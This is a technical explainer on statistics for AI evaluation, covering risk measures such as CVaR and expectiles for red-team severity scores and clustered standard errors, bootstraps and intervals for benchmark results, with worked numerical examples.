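A bank that summarizes its possible losses in one number faces much the same choice as an AI evaluator. In financial mathematics, a *risk measure* is a rule that turns a distribution of losses into a number, and two of the properties mathematicians look for in one are coherence and elicitability. CVaR is coherent, the quantile is elicitable, and expectiles at levels of at least 0.5 have both properties. How much these properties should matter to an evaluator depends on whether severity scores can be treated like amounts of money.

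### The four coherence axioms

In 1999, Philippe Artzner and three colleagues proposed four conditions that any measure used to regulate risk should meet. A measure that meets all four is called *coherent*. In the table, $X$ and $Y$ are two severities that may vary from prompt to prompt, and $\rho$ is the risk measure.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for severity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | $\rho(X)\le\rho(Y)$ if $X\le Y$ on every prompt | A model that is never more harmful cannot get a worse number |
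| Translation invariant | $\rho(X+c)=\rho(X)+c$ | One extra point on every answer adds one point to the summary |
| Positively homogeneous | $\rho(\lambda X)=\lambda\rho(X)$ for $\lambda\ge 0$ | Changing a 0–10 scale to 0–100 multiplies the summary by ten |
| Subadditive | $\rho(X+Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$ | Two harms together are no worse than the sum of their separate numbers |

The mean satisfies all four properties, with equality in the fourth. The quantile satisfies the first three but can fail the fourth. CVaR satisfies all four. It satisfies the fourth because the prompts with the highest totals make up a tenth of all prompts, and the average of $X$ over them cannot exceed its average over the tenth where $X$ is highest. The same is true of $Y$, so the CVaR of the total is at most the sum of the two CVaRs.

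*Statistical inference for expectile-based risk measures* (Krätschmer and Zähle, 2016) shows that expectiles satisfy the first three axioms at every level and the fourth only from 0.5 upwards. Many finance papers give the range as 0.5 and below because they count profits as positive. *Multivariate Extensions of Expectiles Risk Measures* (Maume-Deschamps, Rullière and Said, 2016) lists the rule that connects the two conventions, $e_t(-X)=-e_{1-t}(X)$. An evaluator who converts severity to safety by subtracting each score from 10 should therefore use the 0.1 expectile instead of the 0.9 expectile. For the red-team data, the 0.1 expectile of safety is 4.89, which is 10 minus the 0.9 expectile of severity, 5.11.

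Monotonicity allows a summary to stay the same when some answers get worse, as the quantile and CVaR often do.

Some of the other summaries fail the simpler axioms. The geometric mean isn't translation invariant, because adding one point to every red-team score raises it from 0 to 2.3. A failure rate with a fixed threshold is neither translation invariant nor positively homogeneous.

### Two rare harms

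The quantile can fail subadditivity when harms are rare. Suppose an AI product has two components that each independently cause a harm of size 10 with probability 0.08. The chance of no harm is $0.92^2$, or about 85 percent. The chance of exactly one harm is about 15 percent, and the chance of two is 0.64 percent.

| Summary (level 0.9) | Each component | Sum of the two numbers | Total harm, independent components | Total harm, if both always fail together |
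|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Quantile | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR | 8 | 16 | 10.64 | 16 |
| Expectile | 4.39 | 8.78 | 6.46 | 8.78 |

Each component is harmless more than 90 percent of the time, so its 0.9 quantile is 0. The whole product is harmless only 85 percent of the time, and its quantile is 10. If two teams each reported a quantile of 0, a manager who added the reports would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. The last two columns show that the product also looks safer by its quantile when its components always fail together than when they fail independently, even though joint failures cause a harm of 20.

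CVaR and the expectile both assign the independent product a lower risk because its risk is spread out. With either measure, the sum of the separate risks is an upper limit on the total risk, so teams can safely report their risks separately.

In this example, the quantile violates the axiom only at levels between about 0.85 and 0.92. At level 0.95, each component's quantile is 10 and so is the product's. Emmer and colleagues review cases where subadditivity holds, such as normally distributed losses at levels above 0.5. But safety tests often produce many zeros and a few severe scores, much like the two components here.

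### Elicitability

A statistic is *elicitable* if it uniquely minimises the expected value of some loss function. The mean, the expectile and the quantile are elicitable, with squared, weighted squared and weighted absolute error as their respective loss functions.

One use is regression. An evaluator who wants to predict the 0.9 quantile of severity from a request's topic and language can fit a formula that minimises the quantile's loss. Another use is the comparison of forecasts. Suppose three people predict the 0.9 quantile before the red-team test, and their forecasts are 2, 4 and 9. For each answer, the quantile's loss is 0.9 times the distance if the score is above the forecast, and 0.1 times the distance if it is below. The average losses are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.75, so the forecast of 4 wins, as it should. (Any forecast between 4 and 8 would tie with it, because exactly 90 percent of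 the scores are at or below each of those values.)

Under squared error, the forecast of 2 would have scored best because 2 is the mean. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, warns that a loss function that doesn't match the statistic can rank skilful forecasts below naive ones.

CVaR has no matching loss function. The usual proof shows that CVaR lacks a property all elicitable statistics share: if two populations have the same value of the statistic, any mixture of them has that value too. Elicitable statistics have this property because the expected loss in a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses in its parts, so a number that minimizes the expected loss in both parts also minimizes it in the mixture.

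CVaR breaks this rule. Suppose a model's answers on one subject always score 5 for severity, so its CVaR over the worst tenth is 5. On a second subject, 95 percent of its answers score 0 and 5 percent score 10, which also gives a CVaR of 5. If the evaluator pools the two subjects in equal parts, 2.5 percent of all the answers score 10. The worst tenth then consists of those tens and 7.5 percent fives, so the pooled CVaR is 6.25. It is higher because fives from the first subject replace the zeros that made up half of the second subject's worst tenth.

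### Ziegel's theorem

Ziegel showed that expectiles are the only *law-invariant* measures that are both coherent and elicitable. A law-invariant measure depends on the distribution of the scores and not on which prompt produced which score. All the summaries discussed here are law-invariant. For severities, an expectile is coherent only if its level $t$ is at least 0.5, and the mean is the expectile with $t=0.5$.

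The proof begins with scores that can take only two values. For these, any coherent law-invariant measure is a weighted average of the two values. If the worse value has probability $p$, the mixture rule requires its weight to be

$$\frac{tp}{tp+(1-t)(1-p)}$$

for some constant $t$, which is exactly the weight in an expectile. Ziegel then shows that a measure with these weights must agree with the expectile on every other distribution too. The theorem excludes CVaR at every level above 0. It also excludes the maximum, which is coherent but not elicitable.

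Two years later, Fissler and Ziegel (2015) weakened the case against CVaR in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*. They proved that CVaR is elicitable *jointly* with the quantile, which means that a loss function exists for the pair. A banking regulator could use such a loss function to compare a bank's forecasts with those of a standard method.

 

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give explicit loss functions. Rewritten for severities, with $a=1-\alpha$ as the tail fraction, $q$ as the forecast of the quantile and $c$ as the forecast of CVaR, one of them is

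$$S(q,c,y)=\big(\mathbf 1\{y\ge q\}-a\big)(y-q)+e^{-c}\Big(q+\frac{\max(y-q,0)}{a}-c-1\Big).$$

The first part is the loss for the quantile. In the second part, if $q$ is the correct quantile, the average of $q+\max(y-q,0)/a$ over all the answers equals CVaR, and the loss is then smallest when $c$ equals CVaR.

The drawback, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out, is that only joint forecasts of the quantile and CVaR can be compared. For the red-team data, the correct quantile is 4 and the correct CVaR is 9. A forecaster who gives 2 and 9 has an average loss of 0.850, while one who gives 4 and 6 has a lower loss of 0.705, despite underestimating CVaR by three points. Other loss functions from the same family would weigh the two errors differently, and Fissler and colleagues leave open which one to use.

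They also point out that elicitability matters for deciding which of two forecasts is better, but isn't needed to check whether a single forecast is correct. In their simulation, the usual checks accepted a simplistic forecast even when a better-informed one was available. An evaluator who only describes the results of a finished test makes no forecast, so CVaR's lack of elicitability matters little.

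### Harms that rise and fall together

In exchange for their combination of properties, expectiles above level 0.5 lack *comonotonic additivity*. Two harms are comonotonic if both depend on one common factor and neither ever falls when that factor rises. Combining such harms does not spread the risk, so the risk measure for the total should equal the sum of the measures for each harm. The mean, the quantile and CVaR all have this property.

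Suppose two components of a product use the same language model. The first causes a harm of 10 on the hardest 20 percent of requests, and the second causes the same harm on the hardest 5 percent, so the second fails only when the first does.

| Summary (level 0.9) | First component | Second component | Sum of the two numbers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR | 10 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
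| Expectile | 6.92 | 3.21 | 10.14 | 8.65 |

The expectile of the total is about 1.5 points below the sum of the components' expectiles, as if the components offset each other's risk. Emmer and colleagues warn that such a measure can hide a lack of diversification. This problem does not arise if one harm is always a fixed multiple of the other, as when both components in the earlier example failed together.

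A risk measure that is coherent, law-invariant and comonotonically additive must be a *spectral* measure, which is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Ziegel proved that the mean is the only elicitable spectral measure.

### Whether the axioms suit AI scores

Subadditivity is a reasonable requirement when harms add up. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, models a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Each stage has its own loss distribution, and the total loss can be the sum of the three stages' losses. Perrier represents a switch to AI-driven robots in the warehouse by starting from data on older machines and adding a small probability of an extreme failure. If that probability is 1 percent, the 0.9 quantile of warehouse losses will hardly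 change, but their CVaR may rise a lot.

Perrier simulates the stages together and applies the quantile and CVaR to the total, which works whether or not the measure is subadditive. Subadditivity matters when separate teams assess the stages and nobody models how the stages interact.

Severity grades are different because adding them isn't meaningful. Two answers of severity 5, each giving an attacker partial help, are not equivalent to one answer with full instructions. Evaluators usually *pool* the answers for different subjects into one larger set, which the axioms don't cover. If every subject has a 0.9 quantile of at most 5, so does the pooled set, and the same is true of the expectile. CVaR doesn't have this guarantee. The two subjects with a CVaR of 5, for example, have a pooled CVaR of 6.25. A developer who sets a CVaR limit for each subject should therefore check the pooled figure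 too.

A summary that is translation invariant and homogeneous gives the same rankings after a change of scale that keeps the steps equal, but not necessarily after other changes. Many severity scales are ordinal, meaning that a 6 is worse than a 5 but not by any definite amount. Stretching such a scale unevenly can change rankings by the mean, CVaR or the expectile, but not by the quantile.

For ordinal grades, then, the fact that the quantile is not subadditive is a weak reason to reject it. A better reason is that the quantile does not reflect how severe the answers beyond it are. Coherence is a stronger argument for CVaR or the expectile when the scores measure something that can be added up, such as money lost or hours of downtime.

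### Pass-or-fail scores cannot change the ranking

For pass-or-fail scores, CVaR and the expectile depend only on the failure rate $p$, through the formulas in the two previous sections. Neither ever falls as $p$ rises, so neither can reverse a ranking by failure rate, although CVaR can create ties. The expectile has a simple interpretation in terms of odds:

$$\frac{e_t}{1-e_t}=\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

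At level 0.9, it multiplies the odds of failure by nine, for every model alike.

Reversals become possible again if the evaluator runs each prompt several times and uses the prompt's failure rate as a graded score. Suppose one model fails 10 percent of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on 8 percent of the prompts and never on the rest. The second model has the lower overall failure rate, but it fails 80 percent of the time on its worst tenth of prompts, compared with 10 percent for the first.

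### A reversal with graded scores

Suppose a second model gets a severity score of 2.5 on all 20 red-team prompts, perhaps because it always gives vague, slightly useful help.

| Summary | Red-team example | Model that always scores 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 quantile | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 expectile | 5.11 | 2.5 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 9 | 2.5 |
| Maximum | 10 | 2.5 |

The second model is worse on the mean but better on every tail measure, even at levels that aren't extreme. Its expectile is better at every level above 0.625, a level at which one point of excess balances only 1.67 points of shortfall. Its CVaR is better for any worst fraction smaller than 80 percent, and its quantile is better at any level above 0.8.

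The ranking by mean also depends on the scale and the weighting. If the evaluator squares the scores, the averages become 10.6 for the first model and 6.25 for the second, so the second ranks better. The second also ranks better on the original scale if the five families count equally, because the first model's mean is then 3.1.

### When the measures must agree

With equal weight for each family, the second model has a lower mean, a lower CVaR at every level and a lower expectile at every level above 0.5. It therefore has *second-order stochastic dominance* over the first. For severities, one model dominates another if its CVaR is no higher at any level, including level 0, where CVaR is the mean. The second model's CVaR is always 2.5, and the first model's is never below its mean of 3.1.

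The expectiles have to agree because each one is built from the mean and CVaR. Kuzmenko and colleagues give a formula that, for levels above 0.5, amounts to

$$e_t(X)=\max_{0<s<1}\left[\frac{K}{K+s}\,\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{s}{K+s}\,\text{CVaR}_{1-s}(X)\right],\qquad K=\frac{1-t}{2t-1}.$$

For each worst fraction $s$, the bracket is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, and the expectile is the largest of these averages. For the red-team data with every answer weighted equally, the largest occurs at the worst tenth. The mean is 2 and the CVaR of the worst tenth is 9, so the expectile is $\frac{5}{9}(2) + \frac{4}{9}(9) \approx 5.11$. If one model's mean and CVaRs are no higher than another's, each of its weighted averages is also no higher, and so its expectile is no higher.

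Quantiles can still rank the models differently. With the families weighted equally, the first model has a median of 2, below the second model's 2.5. All quantiles agree only under *first-order* dominance, in which one model is at least as good at every quantile. First-order dominance holds under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. Second-order dominance holds under order-preserving changes that make each further step on the severity scale count for at least as much as the last, such as squaring.

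Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, use both kinds of dominance to rank models. Exact dominance is hard to establish from a sample because the inequality has to hold at every level, so they measure how far the models are from satisfying it. For the second-order version, they compare the accumulated scores in the worst fraction of each model's answers, square the gap at every fraction, and calculate what share of the total comes from fractions where the model being tested for dominance is behind. In the equally weighted red-team comparison, this share is about 0.07 when the model that always scores 2.5 is tested. That is below 0.08, the strictest nonzero threshold in the paper, so the model would count as almost dominant despite its worse mean.

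The researchers compared 12 language models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic quality measures where higher is better. They converted each measure to a position between 0 and 1 among the results of all the models, then combined the eight with a geometric mean. The conversion removes the dependence on the original scales, but it makes a model's score depend on which other models are compared.

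Flan-T5 ranked sixth by *mean win rate*, which measures how often a model beats the others, but close to last in the dominance rankings. Nitsure and colleagues conclude that win rates can overrate risky models because they don't reflect the size of a defeat. This criticism of win rates is sound, but it doesn't show that tail measures disagree with ordinary means, since the mean keeps information that a win rate discards. Flan-T5 was also close to last by first-order dominance, which suggests that its weakness wasn't confined to the tail.

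In a second test, five models completed each of about 20,000 prompts ten times, and a program rated the toxicity of the text. On the combined set of prompts, first-order and second-order dominance gave the same ranking. Changing which text the program rated affected the ranking more. Falcon 40b came fourth when the program rated only the completions, but second when it rated each prompt and completion together.

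## The standard error of a mean with clustered questions

With every answer weighted equally, the 20 red-team scores have a mean of 2.0. Its standard error should show how much that mean would typically change if the evaluator repeated the test with five new requests, each with its own batch of rewordings. The *clustered standard error* estimates this by treating the test as five separate draws, instead of the 20 that the usual formula assumes.

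### From residuals to a standard error

The calculation starts from each score's *residual*, which is the score minus the overall mean. The evaluator adds up the residuals within each family, squares the family sums, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of scores:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(x_i-\bar x)\Big)^2}.$$

| Family | Residuals | Sum | Sum squared |
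|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 four times, −1 four times | −12 | 144 |
| B | −2, −1, −1, 0 | −4 | 16 |
| C | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 6, 8 | 14 | 196 |
| **Total** | | **0** | **360** |

The square root of 360 is about 19, and dividing by 20 gives a standard error of 0.95. If an evaluator ignores the families and squares each residual separately, the squares add up to 132 and the standard error is only 0.57.

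The gap comes from pairs of scores in the same family. Family E contributes 196 to the clustered total, of which 100 is the sum of its two squared residuals (36 plus 64) and 96 is twice their product. Such products are mostly positive here, but they would average about zero over many families if scores within a family were independent.

Clustering can also lower the standard error. Suppose a test contains one true and one false statement from each of 125 records, and a model labels every statement true. It gets one statement right per record, so the residuals cancel within each record and the clustered standard error is zero. Zero is correct here because the model would also score 50 percent on a new set of records.

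An evaluator who weights the families equally can treat the five family means as the data. Their squared distances from 3.1 add up to 47.2, so the standard error is √47.2 / 5, or 1.37. It is larger than 0.95 because family E now has twice the weight.

Published formulas differ slightly in their corrections for small samples. Miller starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds the products of residuals within each cluster:

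$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_g\sum_{i\in g}\sum_{\substack{j\in g\\ j\neq i}}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x).$$

The first term has $n-1$ where the formula above has $n$, so the red-team result is 0.96 instead of 0.95. A larger correction allows for the fact that the evaluator measures residuals from the sample's own mean, which makes the family sums too small on average. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the version that most researchers use. For a mean, it multiplies the squared standard error by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of clusters. With five families this raises 0.95 to 1.06, while with the 588 passages in DROP it would change the standard error by less than a tenth of a percent. (Even the corrected figure is unreliable with only five clusters, a problem that the next section takes up.)

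### Design effect and effective sample size

The *design effect* is the variance of the mean with clustering divided by the variance it would have if the scores were independent. For the red-team mean it is 360/132, or 2.7. Dividing the 20 scores by 2.7 gives an *effective sample size* of about 7, so the 20 scores estimate mean severity about as precisely as scores from seven unrelated prompts would.

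When all clusters have the same size $m$, a short calculation predicts the design effect. Let each score have variance $\sigma^2$, and let two scores from the same cluster have correlation $r$. The sum of a cluster's scores then has a variance of $m\sigma^2$ from the scores themselves, plus $m(m-1)r\sigma^2$ from the pairs. Adding this up over the clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\,r\big],$$

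and the bracket is the design effect. It is 1 when the scores are uncorrelated. When they are perfectly correlated it is $m$, and the effective sample size equals the number of clusters.

Even a weak correlation can greatly increase the variance of the mean when clusters are large. Kaur calculates that a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 in families of 10 prompts and 3.4 in families of 25. In clusters of 1,000, a correlation of only 0.01 would give a design effect of 11. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

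Sometimes the individual scores no longer exist, so nobody can estimate the correlation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had this problem with some failure rates from 670 answers to 52 prompts. It based the intervals on a sample size of 52, which assumes a correlation of 1. These intervals are probably too wide, but they are much safer than intervals based on 670.

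Clusters are rarely equal in size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) follows the survey statistician Leslie Kish in treating the average size as a reasonable substitute for $m$. On the red-team data, where the average size is 4 and the families account for 92 percent of the variation, this substitution gives a design effect of about 3.8 instead of 2.7. The estimate is too high because the family furthest from the mean, E, has only two scores. The average size is useful for planning a test, but once the scores are in, the evaluator should use the sums of residuals.

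The effective sample size also depends on the statistic. If a severity of 5 or more counts as a failure, the same 20 answers have a design effect of 2.4 for the failure rate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found a much larger difference in an experiment with documents, where 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. An evaluator should therefore calculate the effective sample size separately for each summary statistic.

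### How much clustering matters in published tests

Economists had used clustered standard errors for decades before Miller brought them to language-model evaluation in November 2024. He calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three tests. The last two columns of the table follow from his ratios and the formula $1+(m-1)r$.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied correlation | Effective sample size |
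|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 0.5 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 0.1 | about 2,900 |

The MGSM correlation is the most reliable of the three because every problem appears in exactly ten languages. Squaring the ratio of 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.53, so the correlation is $(3.53-1)/9 = 0.28$. The correlations for the reading tests are rough because the formula uses the average number of questions per passage.

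RACE-H has only about a third as many questions as DROP but is equivalent to almost three times as many independent questions. In the MGSM row, the 250 problems in one language would count as 250 independent questions, and the nine translations raise that to about 710. Adding 460 new problems instead of the 2,250 translated questions would have made the overall mean just as precise, though it would not have measured performance in other languages.

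Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. He also concludes that the confidence intervals Meta reported for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most evaluators want to know whether one model is better than another, and for that they can often get a much smaller standard error. If two models were tested on separate sets of questions, the squared standard errors of their means add up. If both answered the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on every question and analyse the differences. A hard question lowers both scores, so most of its effect disappears in the subtraction. In terms of variances,

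$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x_A-\bar x_B)=\operatorname{Var}(\bar x_A)+\operatorname{Var}(\bar x_B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\bar x_A,\bar x_B),$$

so this *paired* comparison is sharper whenever the two models tend to find the same questions difficult. The differences are still clustered, and the evaluator puts them through the same steps as before: subtract the mean difference, add within families, square, sum, take the root and divide by $n$.

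Suppose a developer releases a new version of the red-team model that lowers mean severity from 2.0 to 1.5. In one scenario, severity falls by one point for two answers in each family. In the other, severity falls only in family E, where both answers drop to 4.

| | Two answers in every family improve | Only family E improves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean improvement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard error, unpaired and clustered | 1.27 | 1.08 |
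| Standard error, paired but ignoring families | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Standard error, paired and clustered | 0.12 | 0.51 |

The unpaired standard errors are too large to distinguish either improvement from zero. With pairing, the first improvement is clear, at about four standard errors from zero. The second is only about one standard error from zero, which is appropriate if the claim is about harmful requests in general, because the new version did better on just one request out of five. Without the adjustment for families, the evidence for the second improvement would look stronger than it is.

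In an invented example from Miller, one model scores 2.7 percentage points below another on MGSM. Using an ordinary standard error of 0.9 for each model and no pairing, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 and looks significant. Accounting for clustering raises the standard error to about 2.2, and pairing then lowers it to 1.7. The resulting 95 percent interval runs from −6.1 to +0.7, so the test does not show which model is better.

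Miller understates the benefit of pairing in one calculation. He says that pairing cuts the variance by a third when two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, but his own formula gives a cut of half. He then uses the wrong figure to calculate that an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference with 80 percent probability. The correct number is about 727.

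Multiplying an ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect would be a mistake in a paired comparison, because the design effect for one model's mean includes differences in difficulty between prompts, which pairing removes. *Who Gets Named* therefore compares models by shuffling the outcomes within each prompt many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Its comparisons between groups of prompts, such as prompts in different languages, need a design effect because each prompt belongs to only one group. This design effect has to be calculated within each group, because pooling the groups counts the difference being studied as variation between clusters. In one comparison, pooling raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35.

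### Gaps on a leaderboard

A leaderboard involves many comparisons. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for evaluation statistics and applies it to nine models' MMLU scores from Meta's Llama 3 report. The eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking range from 0.8 to 6.2 percentage points. Three of them (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

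This correction was for the number of comparisons, not for clustering. Nine models form 36 pairs, so at the 5 percent level nearly two pairs would differ significantly by chance, on average, even if all the models were equally good. Chandrahas used Holm's method, which sets a stricter standard for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. Without it, all three gaps would have been significant, since each is slightly more than two ordinary standard errors.

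The analysis was also unpaired. Only the overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas built lists of right and wrong answers that matched them. He argues that three is an upper limit on the number of doubtful gaps, because a paired test on the real answers would be more sensitive. That is true if the questions are independent draws, but if they are clustered, the standard errors are also too small and the number could be higher. Anyone with the answers to each question could check this with the library's function for clustered intervals.

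### When to adjust

Economists routinely adjust standard errors for clustering by state but not by gender, although people of the same gender may also have similar outcomes. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) argue that whether to adjust depends on how the researcher drew the sample and, in an experiment, assigned the treatments, not on whether outcomes are correlated within groups.

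In a 2017 draft, Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million people in 100 clusters. A treatment helped people in half the clusters and harmed those in the other half by the same amount. The researchers drew about 1 percent of the people at random, 10,000 times over. Ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true average effect in 95.0 percent of the samples, while clustered intervals were far wider and contained it in every sample. Every sample included people from all 100 clusters, so the choice of clusters added no sampling error. If the 100 clusters had themselves been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered intervals would have been correct. The data would look the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't determine from the scores alone which one applies.

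For an AI evaluation, the rule works out as follows:

- An evaluator draws 1,000 prompts one at a time from a log of user requests, then sorts them into 12 topics. Scores within a topic are correlated, but another draw would cover the same topics in similar proportions. The evaluator should not cluster by topic.
- A test author picks passages and writes 16 questions about each. Another draw would bring new passages, so the standard error should be clustered by passage.
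- A developer claims only that a model does well on the exact questions in the test. This is the benchmark accuracy discussed earlier, so the evaluator should not cluster by passage.
- A researcher gives one safety instruction to some prompt families and a different instruction to the others. Clustering by family is necessary here even if the researcher drew the prompts independently, because whole families received the same treatment.

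Whether the standard error needs an adjustment for subject depends on the claim being made. A report of accuracy on MMLU's 57 subjects needs none, because the test includes all of them. If the report instead treats the subjects as examples of academic knowledge in general, they are a sample of 57 clusters, and the standard error needs the adjustment.

In an intermediate case, a claim might cover 50 passages and the test include 40 of them. The choice of passages then adds only about a fifth of the variance it would add if the supply were unlimited. The usual clustered formula assumes an unlimited supply, so its standard error is too large. Abadie and colleagues show how large the excess can be in US census data that include every state. For the effect of college on earnings, the ordinary standard error is 0.0012, the clustered one is 0.0269, and their corrected estimate is 0.0035.

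MacKinnon and colleagues follow the more traditional approach, in which the researcher asks where correlation could plausibly arise. For data with several levels, such as questions within passages within books, they describe two common rules of thumb: clustering at the broadest feasible level, and choosing the level that gives the largest standard error. Clustering too narrowly makes standard errors too small, while clustering too broadly loses precision and leaves few clusters.

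Abadie and colleagues have the better argument when the evaluator drew the questions by a known procedure. For most tests, though, the random draw is only an assumption, and in practice the choice to cluster depends on which units a different test author would have replaced. Those would be the passages in DROP and the requests in the red-team test, so clustering by these units is the sensible default for any claim that goes beyond the test itself.

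### Bootstrapping whole clusters

A *bootstrap* estimates a standard error by simulation. The evaluator draws a new sample from the existing data with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the statistic on that sample. The evaluator repeats both steps thousands of times and uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple mean, because the formula gives the standard error directly. The bootstrap is useful for statistics that have no convenient formula.

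Each draw should imitate how the test was built, so the evaluator should draw five families from the red-team table with replacement and keep all the answers in each. Drawing 20 single answers imitates a test with 20 unrelated prompts and gives a standard error of 0.57, the same as the formula gives when the evaluator ignores the families. More repetitions only bring the result closer to that wrong number.

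The severe answers drop out more often when the evaluator draws families instead of single answers. Both the 8 and the 10 are missing from about 12 percent of the samples of single answers, while family E, which contains them, is missing from 33 percent of the samples of families. Drawing families also makes the number of answers vary. A draw of A, A, A, B and C has 32 answers with a mean of 0.75, while a draw of B, C, D, E and E has 14 answers with a mean of 3.9.

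*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proves that intervals from this method become accurate as the number of items grows, if different items are independent. Scores within an item may depend on one another in any way, because the bootstrap keeps each item's scores together.

Accounting for clustering can have a modest effect on published results. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four language models by the research ideas they propose. Its 1,200 comparisons come in 200 groups of six, and the comparisons in each group share the same background literature and four proposals. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27 percent, but the most common ranking was the same in all 10,000 repetitions.

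Even weak clustering can make an ordinary bootstrap misleading. Anglin simulated a program that classifies texts, with about three texts from each writer and a within-writer correlation of roughly 0.1. The design effect is about 1.2, yet the ordinary bootstrap's 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only about 92 percent of the time.

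## Intervals when clusters are few or failures are rare

The usual 95 percent interval uses a multiplier of 1.96 because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent quantities is roughly normally distributed. In a clustered test, the independent quantities are the clusters, so a thousand scores from five prompt families provide only five independent quantities.

With so few clusters, one unusual family can make the distribution of the mean far from normal. The standard error is also unreliable, because the evaluator estimates it from a handful of family results. A *t interval* corrects for this unreliability by using a larger multiplier. If $G$ family means have standard deviation $s$, the interval is

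$$\bar y_{\text{cluster}} \pm t_{G-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{G}},$$

where the multiplier $t_{G-1}$ is 2.78 for five clusters, 2.26 for ten, 2.05 for 30 and 1.98 for 100.

The red-team family means (0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 9) have a standard deviation of 3.4, so the interval is 3.1 ± 4.3, or −1.2 to 7.4. Severity can't be negative, so the test shows little more than that the mean severity for harmful requests in general is probably below 7.4.

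Even this interval assumes that the family means are roughly normal, which is doubtful when one of them is 9. If one harmful request in ten is as bad as family E, a test with five requests will include no such request 59 percent of the time. Without family E, the interval would be 1.6 ± 1.8, less than half as wide, and nobody could tell from the scores that anything was missing.

For pass-or-fail scores, the standard error of a failure rate $p$ from $n$ independent answers is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If no answer fails, this is zero and the interval has zero width, as if the evaluator had proved that the model never fails. The clustered standard error is also zero, and the t and bootstrap intervals also have zero width, because the scores don't vary. With one failure in 20 answers, the normal interval runs from −5 to 15 percent, although a failure rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM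 Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both problems in published results from a tool-use test with 20 questions.

The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It includes every failure rate compatible with the data, using the standard error that each rate would imply instead of the one calculated from the observed rate. For one failure in 20 it runs from 1 to 24 percent, and for no failures in 20 it runs from 0 to 16 percent. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 independent questions, while Wilson intervals performed well even with far fewer. But the Wilson interval also assumes independent answers, so it doesn't account for clustering.

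### Giving each cluster its own rate

If an evaluator calculates a failure rate separately for each prompt family, a family with two answers can only get a rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent. Pooling all the answers gives a more stable rate but hides the differences between families. As a compromise, a *hierarchical model* assumes that each family has its own rate and that these rates come from a common distribution, which the evaluator estimates from all the families together.

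For failure rates, the common distribution is often a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose it has mean $\mu$ and concentration $d$, where a high $d$ means that the families have similar rates. If $k$ of a family's $n$ answers fail, the estimate for that family is

$$\frac{d\mu + k}{d + n}.$$

This is the rate the family would have if the evaluator had seen $d$ extra answers, of which a share $\mu$ failed. Estimates for small families therefore move further towards the average. If $\mu$ is 10 percent and $d$ is 8, the estimate is 28 percent for a family with two failures in two answers and 74 percent for a family with 20 failures in 20. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage* or *partial pooling*. The number of failures in a family then has a *beta-binomial* distribution, and the intra-cluster correlation is $1/(1+d)$, or 0.11 in this example.

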